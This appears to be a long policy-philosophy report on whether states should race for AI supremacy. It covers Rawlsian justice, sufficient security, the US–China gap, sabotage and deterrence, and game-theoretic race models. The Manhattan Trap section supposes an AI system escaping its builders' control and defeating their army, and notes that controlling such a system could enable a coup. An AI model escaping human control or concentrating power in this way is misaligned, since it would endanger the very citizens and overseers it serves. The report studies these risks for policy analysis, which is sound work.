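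AI makes Rawls's explanation of national wealth less convincing. He thinks wealth depends mostly on a people's political culture and hard work, and notes that Japan did well with few natural resources while Argentina struggled with many. But if machines do most of the work, even a hard-working people may be unable to sell its labour abroad. A well-governed country might recover with foreign help, then lose its income again and need more help a few years later. The duty to assist, which Rawls expected to end, could then last for decades.

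The target may also rise because, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out, what people can claim as a human right depends partly on the technology of their time. Rawls counts security among the basic human rights. If a government can't keep its people safe without AI that protects the water supply, then helping it govern decently includes helping it get that AI.

### Peoples that depend on each other

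Allen Buchanan, who rejected the idea that a state exists only to serve its own citizens, thinks Rawls's theory suits a world of separate sovereign states that no longer exists. *Rawls's Law of Peoples: Rules for a Vanished Westphalian World* (2000) argues that Rawls treats societies as if they largely supported themselves and controlled how wealth was distributed within their borders. But international rules on trade, finance and property greatly affect how each society fares. AI makes the criticism stronger. If a Kenyan bank runs on an American model and Taiwanese chips, Kenya's own institutions determine only part of what happens to the bank.

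Rawls can reply that he doesn't ignore trade. His representatives would agree to fair trading standards, a cooperative bank and a body like the United Nations, and he says peoples must correct any unjustified effects these have on how wealth is distributed. But he assumes that the larger and richer nations won't try to monopolise the market. A country that restricts other countries' access to chips to gain supremacy in AI is doing something very close to that.

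Thomas Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, objects that Rawls applies different standards within and between societies. Within a society, Rawls counts only the interests of individuals and requires the rules to protect the worst off. But the representatives who choose the rules between societies care only about their peoples' independence, equality and stability, so they take no direct interest in how poor anyone is.

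Pogge describes a world in which 15 per cent of people live in countries with an average income of $30,000, and everyone else lives in countries with an average of $1,200. The rich countries produce 82 per cent of the world's output. They use access to their markets to win favourable rules on patents, loans and trade, which makes them richer and gives them more power in the next negotiation. Rawls warns that this can happen within a society, where many bargains that are each fair can add up to an unfair result. Rawls's duty of assistance sets a minimum for poor countries but does not improve the terms on which they trade.

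Pogge thinks Rawls's representatives would want less inequality even if they cared only about peoples. A country well above the minimum is less likely to fall below it. Large gaps also encourage corruption, because officials in poor countries can gain more by pleasing rich foreigners than by serving their own citizens. A health minister who could sell patients' records to a foreign AI company would face this temptation.

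Charles Beitz had argued since the 1970s that a global economy calls for global principles of distributive justice, like those Rawls proposed for a single society. Rawls answers with an example of two equally rich peoples, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a quieter life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the first people to pay for the second one's choice. Pogge replies that those left poorer may be children who chose nothing, and that international rules help determine how much poorer they are. Differences between countries don't show that these rules have no effect, just as differences between students' marks don't show that their teacher has no effect.

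Rawls's example works well for a people that turns down AI because it values traditional work, but badly for one that wants AI and can't buy chips because another government has forbidden the sale.

*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* defends Rawls on different grounds, arguing that egalitarian principles between peoples would needlessly duplicate entitlements. This is reasonable for schooling, since a Dutch girl with a right to a good education from the Netherlands may gain little from a second right to it against the whole world. But her government can't give her an effective right against domination by a state it is powerless to resist, so an international limit on supremacy would not be redundant.

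### When a lead lasts

Rawls gives three reasons to care about inequality within a society: it can leave poor people in hardship, it can lead others to treat them as inferiors, and it can let the rich control politics. Between peoples, he thinks the duty of assistance deals with hardship, and that a people that feels inferior can save more, borrow, or decide that wealth matters less to it. He also thinks peoples already have fair standing with each other because the second original position represents them as equals.

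These answers are much weaker if one country has a large, lasting AI lead. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and AI lets the first grow by 10 per cent a year while the second grows by 2 per cent. After 30 years the first is nearly ten times as rich. The second could save more, but that won't close the gap if the first country's AI keeps finding ways to build better AI. If the second country's government has to ask the first for permission before it passes a law, its people may also be right to think that others treat them as inferiors.

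The effect on politics is the most serious. Rawls complains that when American politicians depend on wealthy donors, Congress becomes a place where people buy and sell laws. Kenya's parliament would be under similar pressure if it debated a tax on foreign AI companies while the country leading in AI could shut down Kenya's banks, even though the two countries are equals in Rawls's thought experiment.

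A lasting lead therefore gives Rawls reasons, within his own theory, to limit inequality of power between peoples, but not to equalise their incomes. He could accept Americans being ten times as rich as Kenyans if Kenyans could still govern themselves well, choose between suppliers, protect their own computers and refuse American terms. The case for limits is also weaker if other countries catch up within a few years, as they have with many technologies, and strongest if the leader can decide whether anyone else may catch up.

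Representatives behind the veil of ignorance who foresaw a commanding lead in AI would probably want guaranteed access to defensive AI, a chip market that no country could close to peaceful buyers, and shared control of the most powerful systems. Real governments would find these terms easiest to accept while they were unsure who would win, because a country that knows it has won has much less reason to agree.

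## Whether protecting citizens takes supremacy or only enough security

Rawls and the liberal nationalists would let a people build enough AI to defend itself, and would accept supremacy only in an emergency that nothing less could meet. NECESSITY, the premise that protecting citizens requires AI supremacy, implies that this emergency is the normal state of affairs. The alternative is sufficient security, which means enough capability to deter or withstand serious threats to citizens, but not enough to dominate other countries.

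### How much is enough

A frightened official will always want more protection, so a government needs pass-or-fail tests of whether its citizens are secure enough. The table gives a test for each main threat and compares it with what supremacy would involve.

| Threat | Test of sufficient security | What supremacy would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by another state | After the worst AI-assisted first strike that planners think plausible, the country could still retaliate so heavily that nobody would gain by attacking | The country could attack any other and prevent serious retaliation |
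| AI-enabled cyberattacks and engineered diseases | Hospitals, water and power recover within days of an attack, and vaccines against a new disease arrive within a set number of months | The country could disable any other's services, and nobody could stop it |
| Dependence that permits coercion | Essential services could run for a year if any one foreign supplier cut off chips, models or minerals | Other countries depend on it and can't refuse its terms |

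Officials would have to argue about the exact numbers, but they could check many of the results in exercises where a friendly team plays the attacker using the best available AI. Every country could pass the tests in the middle column at once, whereas only one could be supreme.

Having the best models isn't enough to protect citizens. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen point out in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the American think tank CSIS, that China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths, which the AI industry needs. A better American model wouldn't remove that dependence, but stockpiles and new mines would reduce it.

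The tests also get harder as attackers' AI improves. A hospital that could withstand the hackers of 2024 may be helpless against those of 2027, so a country has to keep its defensive AI close to the best that any attacker has. Sufficient security can therefore be expensive, and it may require a country to stay among the leaders in AI.

### Why staying close might fail

Defenders of supremacy can reply that staying close may be impossible once AI builds better AI. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and the leader automates its AI research, which then goes ten times as fast. When the second country automates its own research six months later, the leader has made what would once have been five years of progress. Its lead in ability is now ten times what it was, even though it is still only six months ahead in time, and that lead will keep growing if better AI speeds up research further.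 Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that the leader could use its AI to interfere with its rival's research and to invent new weapons. A country that has enough security today might therefore lose it within a year and be unable to recover it.

Equality may also be unstable if neither side can check it. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that inspectors would have to confirm that known AI systems lacked dangerous abilities and that there were no other powerful systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Without such checks, each government has reason to fear that the other is secretly pulling ahead, and so to try to pull ahead first. In a simple game-theoretic model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the two powers end up sabotaging each other even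 though both would grow fastest by cooperating.

This is a serious argument, but it establishes NECESSITY only if some country is bound to become supreme. Otherwise, preventing Chinese supremacy is enough. Secrecy is also less dangerous when safety doesn't depend on exact equality. During the Cold War, neither superpower had to know whether the other had a few hundred extra missiles, as long as enough of its own would survive an attack to retaliate.

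So NECESSITY depends on whether a lead in AI would last, whether it would bring military dominance, and whether a country could gain it without provoking a war.

### How far ahead the United States is

Measurements of the American lead seem to contradict each other. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best model has been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. But Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model just 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure of around 3 per cent.

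These figures can all be right, because a small difference in scores may take months to make up.

The lead has also fluctuated. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another American think tank, reports that the gap on Epoch's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then rose to about nine that November. A later comparison puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 158, a smaller gap than the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest leading models on preliminary tests of hacking ability, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). General scores may therefore understate the American lead in one of the abilities that matter most for security.

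Chinese companies have kept up partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic has accused four of them of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP, which reports these figures, also credits Chinese engineers with advances of their own. In mid-November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut American controls on chips.

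American countermeasures have since begun to work. The Chinese company Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. A nine-month gap would still be well within the range of the past three years.

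The gap between the United States and China is also a poor guide to how long dangerous abilities will stay limited to a few groups. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. An American lead over China won't protect a hospital in Ohio from a criminal with a downloaded model, but better defences might.

Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through means such as distillation and smuggled chips. If much of China's progress depends on American models, it would slow when American progress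 did, and a nine-month pause might shorten the lead by much less than nine months. Nobody knows how much of its progress does, but the larger the share, the less America needs a commanding lead to be careful.

The United States leads, but only by months, and other countries keep catching up with what its companies invent. That counts against NECESSITY as long as AI develops roughly as it has since 2023. It doesn't refute the argument about AI that builds AI, because a country that automated research seven months before its rival might not need a larger lead.

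### From better models to military power

To be supreme over a nuclear-armed rival, a state must be able to attack it without suffering unacceptable retaliation. If the rival had 600 warheads and AI made it possible to disable 95 per cent of them, the remaining 30 could still destroy most of the attacker's largest cities. Delaney notes that governments can make nuclear control systems very hard to hack by disconnecting them from outside networks. He also doubts that stranger methods, such as using tiny drones to block launchers, would stop every missile. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues debate whether AI that matches human abilities would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner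 of a race could completely dominate the losers.

Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, expects AI to advance through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that there would therefore be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. Scientists would still have to test what AI discovered, and factories would have to make it. Gradual progress seems less likely now that AI does a growing share of AI research. His point about factories is stronger, since a country that designed a perfect missile defence would still need time to build it. But that point applies less to cyberattacks, which need no factories.

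Nuclear deterrence complicates the case for seeking supremacy to protect Americans. A country with a large AI lead would find it easiest to dominate countries that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Zambia, and hardest to dominate China and Russia. So the lead might not remove the dangers that Americans fear.

Deterrence should also reassure Americans if China gets ahead in AI, because their missiles would still make an invasion suicidal. But deterrence wouldn't stop an untraceable cyberattack or terrorists who released an engineered disease. A dominant America might catch more culprits, but its people would still need secure computers and a good supply of vaccines.

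### The threat of sabotage

Seeking AI supremacy could also provoke attacks from rivals. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it dominate them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Sabotage could begin with secret cyberattacks on AI training and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to seek supremacy.

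Delaney breaks the argument into three steps. First, China comes to believe that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Second, it responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first step a probability of about 70 per cent and each later step about 60 per cent if the earlier ones have happened, so the whole sequence is about 25 per cent likely. These are one researcher's guesses, but they also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could lead to war between nuclear powers.

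In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised relying on such threats, and Mazarr has since repeated their main objections. They argue that the threat isn't believable because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. AI progress also has no obvious point at which to strike, and spies could easily misjudge it. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, and a mistake could start a war. Mazarr adds that the proposal misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a constant threat to strike first.

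Delaney replies that Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its planes, but the uncertainty still deters it. Delaney adds that China could begin with small cyberattacks, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

The critics are probably right that governments shouldn't adopt sabotage as a policy. But pursuing supremacy could still provoke an attack, because a frightened government might try one even if it was unlikely to work. Belief in a decisive lead can make American officials more reckless too. In crisis exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views about the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

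### Planning to be safe without winning

Some strategists think the United States can protect itself whoever leads in AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race between countries that each expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A country whose missiles can survive an attack has no need to fire first in a panic. Similarly, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

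Under Mazarr's own plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI abroad and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would become more resilient, for instance by spreading out its data centres and preparing essential services to keep working when their computers fail.

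Resilience may help even a country that loses the race to invent advanced AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares inventing advanced AI to a sprint, followed by a marathon of using it. Accidents, misuse and disruption slow countries down in the marathon. A country that adopts AI a year late but suffers half as many damaging failures could be better off after ten years. This is a good answer to people who fear that second place means poverty, but a weaker one to those who fear that the first country to invent advanced AI could stop all others from using it.

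Lonergan and Jensen reach a similar view through restraint, a school of American foreign policy that considers the country very secure already and wants it to fight fewer wars abroad. On this view, a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it's large enough to undermine American security. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, and they expect several centres of AI power, as there are several nuclear powers. They still want the United States to try to lead, mainly by investing at home. They also recommend looser regulation of AI companies, so a reader who fears accidents might accept their foreign policy but reject their domestic advice.

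All these plans might fail if a rival's AI suddenly gained five years on everyone else's, because secure hospitals and dispersed data centres might not help for long. Mazarr proposes staying close enough that no rival can get so far ahead. That might require an enormous effort, and if the United States couldn't monitor Chinese progress, it might have to aim for a modest lead to be sure of not falling behind. But that is still very different from seeking a lead that no one can challenge. Officials could judge a modest lead by whether Americans were safe, and they could give some of it up in return for reliable inspections.

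### Promises from a dominant state

A defender of supremacy might want the United States to gain a commanding lead and promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest examine how it could make such a promise believable, and they see two main problems. How a country behaves now may be weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could resist it. Even if today's leaders are sincere, power may change them, or voters may replace them.

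The usual ways of showing good faith work badly here. An expensive gesture of peace by the United States would not prove good intentions, because an aggressive American government would spend the money just as willingly. It would have even more to gain from keeping China calm until it was too late. A public promise puts a country's reputation at stake, but a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation could tolerate a bad reputation.

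Patell and Guest think escrow might do better. The United States would hand over assets that it would forfeit if it broke its word, but those assets would have to be worth more to it than domination. American companies could also train their AI to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals completely reliable, let alone prove to China that they are.

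Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which China doubts that supremacy is possible or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. Several modest measures together might then keep China from becoming afraid enough to go to war. Patell and Guest recommend considering restraint for America's own sake, because even winning a war would be extremely damaging to the country.

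The promise is hardest to believe when the state making it could overpower every other state. A state that aims only for sufficient security has less to promise, and its rivals can protect themselves if it lies.

### What vaccine nationalism suggests

Governments faced a related problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought up scarce vaccines for their own people. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2021) proposed a limit they call Fair Priority for Residents. Under this limit, a government may keep only the doses it needs, alongside reasonable public health measures, to hold deaths among its residents at a non-crisis level. They set that level at the number of deaths in a bad flu season, a risk that societies tolerate without lockdowns.

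Suppose a bad flu season kills 100 people a week in some country, and COVID-19 is killing 500. The government may keep its vaccine until deaths fall to about 100 a week. It must then do its part to help other countries, even though vaccinating more of its own healthy young adults would save a few more residents. Inventing the vaccine, paying for the research, or wanting extra doses to protect its economy does not exempt it from this duty.

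A threshold for AI could also be based on dangers that people already tolerate. Before AI could find software flaws by itself, hackers disrupted some hospitals every year, and governments dealt with this without emergency powers. A government could keep a scarce defensive model at home until AI-enabled attacks did no more damage than hackers used to do in a bad year, and should then offer the model's protection abroad. The government would also have to make sure its own hospitals installed ordinary security updates, just as it can't neglect public health and then claim more vaccine.

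War has no equivalent of a flu season, but Americans have lived for decades with rivals that could destroy their cities. Their government could try to keep the danger from foreign AI no greater than this nuclear danger. Americans put up with the nuclear danger only because they couldn't remove it, but much the same could be said of flu, and trying to remove the nuclear danger by force would have been far more dangerous than living with it.

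The comparison with vaccines has limits, because doses don't threaten the people who lack them. A vaccinated American is, if anything, less likely to infect a Kenyan. But a model that finds flaws in a hospital's computers can help people repair or attack them, so foreigners may object to a leading state building such models as well as to its withholding them. Making more vaccine than a country needed for itself still benefited everyone, while building more powerful AI than it needs to be safe may endanger people elsewhere.

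Sharing a powerful model with a hostile country is also riskier than sharing doses, because the model might hurt the sender and the doses can't. A government that had reached the threshold could still refuse to give China such a model while giving friendly countries supervised access.

An AI threshold would also be easier to abuse. Anyone can follow a count of weekly deaths, but the danger from a rival's secret AI can only be estimated, and many of the estimates are classified. An official who wanted supremacy could always estimate that citizens weren't safe yet. To restrain such an official, the threshold would have to depend partly on evidence that outsiders could check, such as how long hospitals took to recover in practice attacks.

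## When a race endangers the citizens it is meant to protect

SAFETY, the premise that seeking supremacy makes citizens safer on balance, can fail even if officials estimate every danger honestly. Racing might put Americans in more danger whatever China does. Or it might be the safer choice for each country, given what the other is doing, and still leave both peoples in more danger than if neither had raced. Critics of the race often conflate these two claims. The claim that both peoples are in more danger if both countries race is much easier to establish, but it gives a single government much less reason to stop.

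### Two parents and two children

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that common-sense morality, which tells us to give priority to our own children, can be collectively self-defeating. If everyone succeeds in giving their own children priority, all the children may end up worse off than if nobody had.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a daughter and can't communicate. Each girl is about to suffer two injuries, one that would put her in hospital for four days and one that would add another ten. Her own parent can prevent only the lesser injury, and the other girl's parent can prevent only the greater one. Each parent has time to prevent just one injury. The table shows how many days Anna's daughter would spend in hospital.

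| | Ben helps his own daughter | Ben helps Anna's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Anna helps her own daughter | 10 | 0 |
| Anna helps Ben's daughter | 14 | 4 |

Anna spares her daughter four days in hospital by helping her, whatever Ben does. Ben can reason the same way about his daughter, but if both parents act on this reasoning, each girl spends ten days there when she could have spent four. This happens even though both parents are acting entirely for someone else. Game theorists call such a situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both refused.

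Parfit didn't think every theory with this result is mistaken. Pursuing your own interests may be good advice for each person, even if a group of people who follow it does badly. But he thought of morality as a code for all of us to follow together, so he held that a morality needs revision if it fails by its own standards when we all follow it.

He revises the principle so that, ideally, everyone in such a case should do what makes each person's aims turn out better. Anna and Ben should each help the other's daughter. In practice, each person should do this if she believes that enough others will. If Anna expects Ben to look after his own daughter, she may look after hers. The revision doesn't require her to care about both girls equally, because her own daughter also gains when both parents follow it.

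One objection is that Anna did nothing wrong by helping her daughter, since she could not control Ben. Parfit can agree about Anna if she had no reason to expect Ben's help. He is criticising a code that would require both parents to help their own children even if each could count on the other's help.

Someone might also object that a mother has a duty to look after her child herself, not only to see that the child is all right. This is partly right, but a father who held back a stronger swimmer so that he could rescue his daughter himself would be caring about the wrong thing. The objection hardly applies to governments, because a family in Ohio wants its electricity to stay on and has no reason to mind whether an American lead or a treaty keeps it on.

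Another objection is that common-sense morality already solves the problem by telling people to keep their promises. If Anna and Ben had telephones, they could promise to help each other's daughters. This works for two parents who trust each other, but less well for thousands of fishermen who each overfish to feed their own children, because they can't all exchange promises. Anna may also find it hard to keep a promise to a stranger while her own daughter is in pain.

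### Two governments

Parfit's argument applies to an AI race if each government protects its own people in a way that endangers the other's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing lowers the danger to a country's own citizens by five percentage points, because its rival is less likely to dominate them, and raises the danger to the rival's citizens by the same amount. Suppose also that racing adds two points to the danger for everyone, because companies in a hurry are more likely to lose control of their systems.

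If the United States races alone, Americans are three points safer than if neither country races. If China races alone, Americans are seven points less safe. If both race, the effects on the balance of power cancel out, and both peoples are four points less safe. So an American official can truthfully say that racing makes Americans three points safer, whatever China does, and a Chinese official can say the same about Chinese people. In such a case SAFETY is true for each government on its own but false for the two together, because when both race, both peoples are less safe than if neither had.

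Now suppose that each racer adds six points to the shared danger instead of two. Compared with a world where neither country races, Americans face one more point of danger if only the United States races, 11 more if only China races and 12 more if both race. Holding back is therefore one point safer for Americans whether or not China races. An American official could then decide against racing without a treaty, trust in China or concern for Chinese people.

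The result changes when a country's racing adds more danger for its own citizens than protection. To show that racing is wrong for the United States whatever China does, a critic has to establish that American racing does this to Americans. It isn't enough to show that two racing countries do worse than two cautious ones.

If the dilemma is real, Parfit's revision is hard for officials to accept, because it requires the American government not to race even when China is certain to hold back and racing would make Americans three points safer. An official who sees herself as a trustee may say that she has no right to give up that safety. But trustees can make binding agreements. An aunt who runs her niece's farm may agree with the neighbours to share a river, and she must then leave them their water even on days when her niece could use it. The niece benefits because the neighbours limit their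 use too, which they would have no reason to do if her aunt couldn't commit the farm to the agreement.

Unlike the parents in Parfit's example, Trump and Xi can communicate, and they met in September 2026. Their governments can make promises, so they most need a reason to believe each other. They also differ from the parents because they don't stand to gain equally. A country that expects to win the race gives up more by holding back, and may demand more in return.

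### How the scores change the advice

The usual defence of racing, as summarised in the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that if we don't build it, they will, and that this would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with this defence and changes it step by step. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. At each step, the paper scores every outcome for a country, and only the order of the scores matters. The last row below is this report's addition, and it changes one more score to show what it would take for racing to be worse whatever the rival does.

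| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| A mutual race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race if the rival does; otherwise a tie |
| Cooperation has large benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
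| A mutual race is worse than losing | 5 | 3 | -1 | 0 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

In every row, including the one that represents the case for racing, both countries do worse if both race than if neither does. A defender of racing can therefore accept that a race is bad for everyone and still recommend racing.

In the fourth row, the situation has become a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each country prefers to hold back if the other will, and to race if the other races. Neither has to sacrifice its own citizens' interests for the other's, so ordinary partiality is enough for both to hold back once each trusts the other. Parfit's revision is needed only in the first two rows.

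The last row is the only one in which holding back is best whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a footnote, noting that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. But they don't include it in their scores, and they take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race.

Some of their steps are questionable. They lower the score for a mutual race because of its dangers but leave the score for racing alone unchanged, though a country that races alone can also lose control of its systems. Lowering that score too would strengthen their case. However, they also raise the score for mutual restraint from three to five because cooperation brings benefits such as shared safety rules. Two countries that hold back without coordinating don't get those benefits, so the higher score partly assumes an agreement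 the countries have yet to reach.

The score for racing alone also depends on what a government wants. A government that only wants to keep its people safe from domination gains little by outrunning a rival that has stopped, but one that wants supremacy gains a great deal and might score that outcome at six instead of three. The fourth row would then become a prisoner's dilemma again. If an American government announces that it wants unchallenged dominance, it gives China reason to think the United States would race even if China were cautious, which makes caution riskier for China.

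### When the prize is also the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that supporters of a race to superintelligence usually make. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous to the country that wins it.

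An AI system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The system would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But the faster it improves, the less time engineers have to find out whether their methods of control still work. The power and speed that would make the race worth winning therefore also make it more dangerous to try.

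Rivals may also attack before the system is finished. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid a serious risk of this in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the main American reason to race would disappear. The United States might hide how close it was to success, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for caution. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. The American lead would disappear if Chinese spies could steal the results, but stopping them would give China more reason to attack.

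Even a safe victory could harm Americans. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the government, would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. The scores in these models therefore have to measure what happens to citizens, because the officials who would control the system might benefit from a victory in which other Americans lost their democracy. If the race is justified as a way to protect citizens, that outcome can't be counted as a gain.

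Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument doesn't show that the dangers outweigh the benefits. They also describe a case in which a government would race despite the dangers. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system and either lose control or dominate everyone. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. But the 20 per cent could change, and an agreement that cut it to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if Americans cared about nobody else.

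### What a second racer adds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, work out when a race is a dilemma and when it is a problem of trust. Two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster and riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If one country speeds up and the other doesn't, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if

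(0.5 - *x*)(*A* - *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by speeding up alone. If that gain is smaller than *c*, each country prefers to keep the normal pace as long as the other does.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a country that speeds up alone wins 70 per cent of the time. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each can expect 60. A country that speeds up alone can expect 76, a gain of 16, before subtracting the expected harm from the risk it takes. Speeding up is still worthwhile if that harm is 10, but if it is 30, the country can expect only 46, less than if it had kept to the normal pace.

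But if the other country has already sped up, joining it gains 16, however large the risk. This follows from the model's assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the risk the first creates. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their results. In the example, if the second racer added more than 16 to the harm, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

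The assumption that a second racer adds no danger seems wrong for most of these risks. Two hurried companies can have more accidents than one, and a close competitor gives each a reason to skip tests. The assumption would be nearly right only if the first racer was already almost certain to cause a catastrophe, in which case winning would hardly matter.

In another version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, earning something from ordinary AI along the way, and AGI may arrive in any round. If the risk lowers a country's payoff by 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the normal pace is stable if it earns at least 0.7 more per round than speeding up alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 more. If countries can also punish a rival for speeding up by speeding up themselves, cooperation is easier while AGI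 is far away, because there is still time for the punishment to hurt. This suggests that governments should make agreements early. The result is less encouraging if speeding up immediately brings better products and more revenue, as it often does for AI companies.

Repetition can also make the rivalry worse, as it does in the RAND paper by Philip Root, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. New weapons and the possibility of a first strike worsen it too. Root finds that the two powers might have reason to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

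### How bad defeat would be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which a country can be better off holding back, whatever its rival does. Each of two states either races to superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

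Suppose the states are evenly matched and fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and there is no catastrophe. If one races alone, the formulas give it an 82 per cent chance of winning, with a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both race, each again has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. So a state that pauses while its rival races loses most of its chance of winning and lowers the risk of catastrophe by only three percentage points.

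Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose the winner takes everything and a catastrophe would kill everyone. If citizens' lives under a dominant rival would be worth less than about 61 per cent of what they would be worth after a safe victory, the formulas favour racing whatever the rival does. If they would be worth more than about 90 per cent, the formulas favour pausing whatever the rival does. In between, each state should do what the other does.

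Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about racing because they expect different things from a Chinese victory. Someone who expects slavery will want to race, while someone who expects a loss of influence and some unwelcome trade rules may want to pause even if China doesn't. American officials tend to describe defeat in the worst terms, and they may be right, but they would probably lose more from it than a nurse in Ohio would. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

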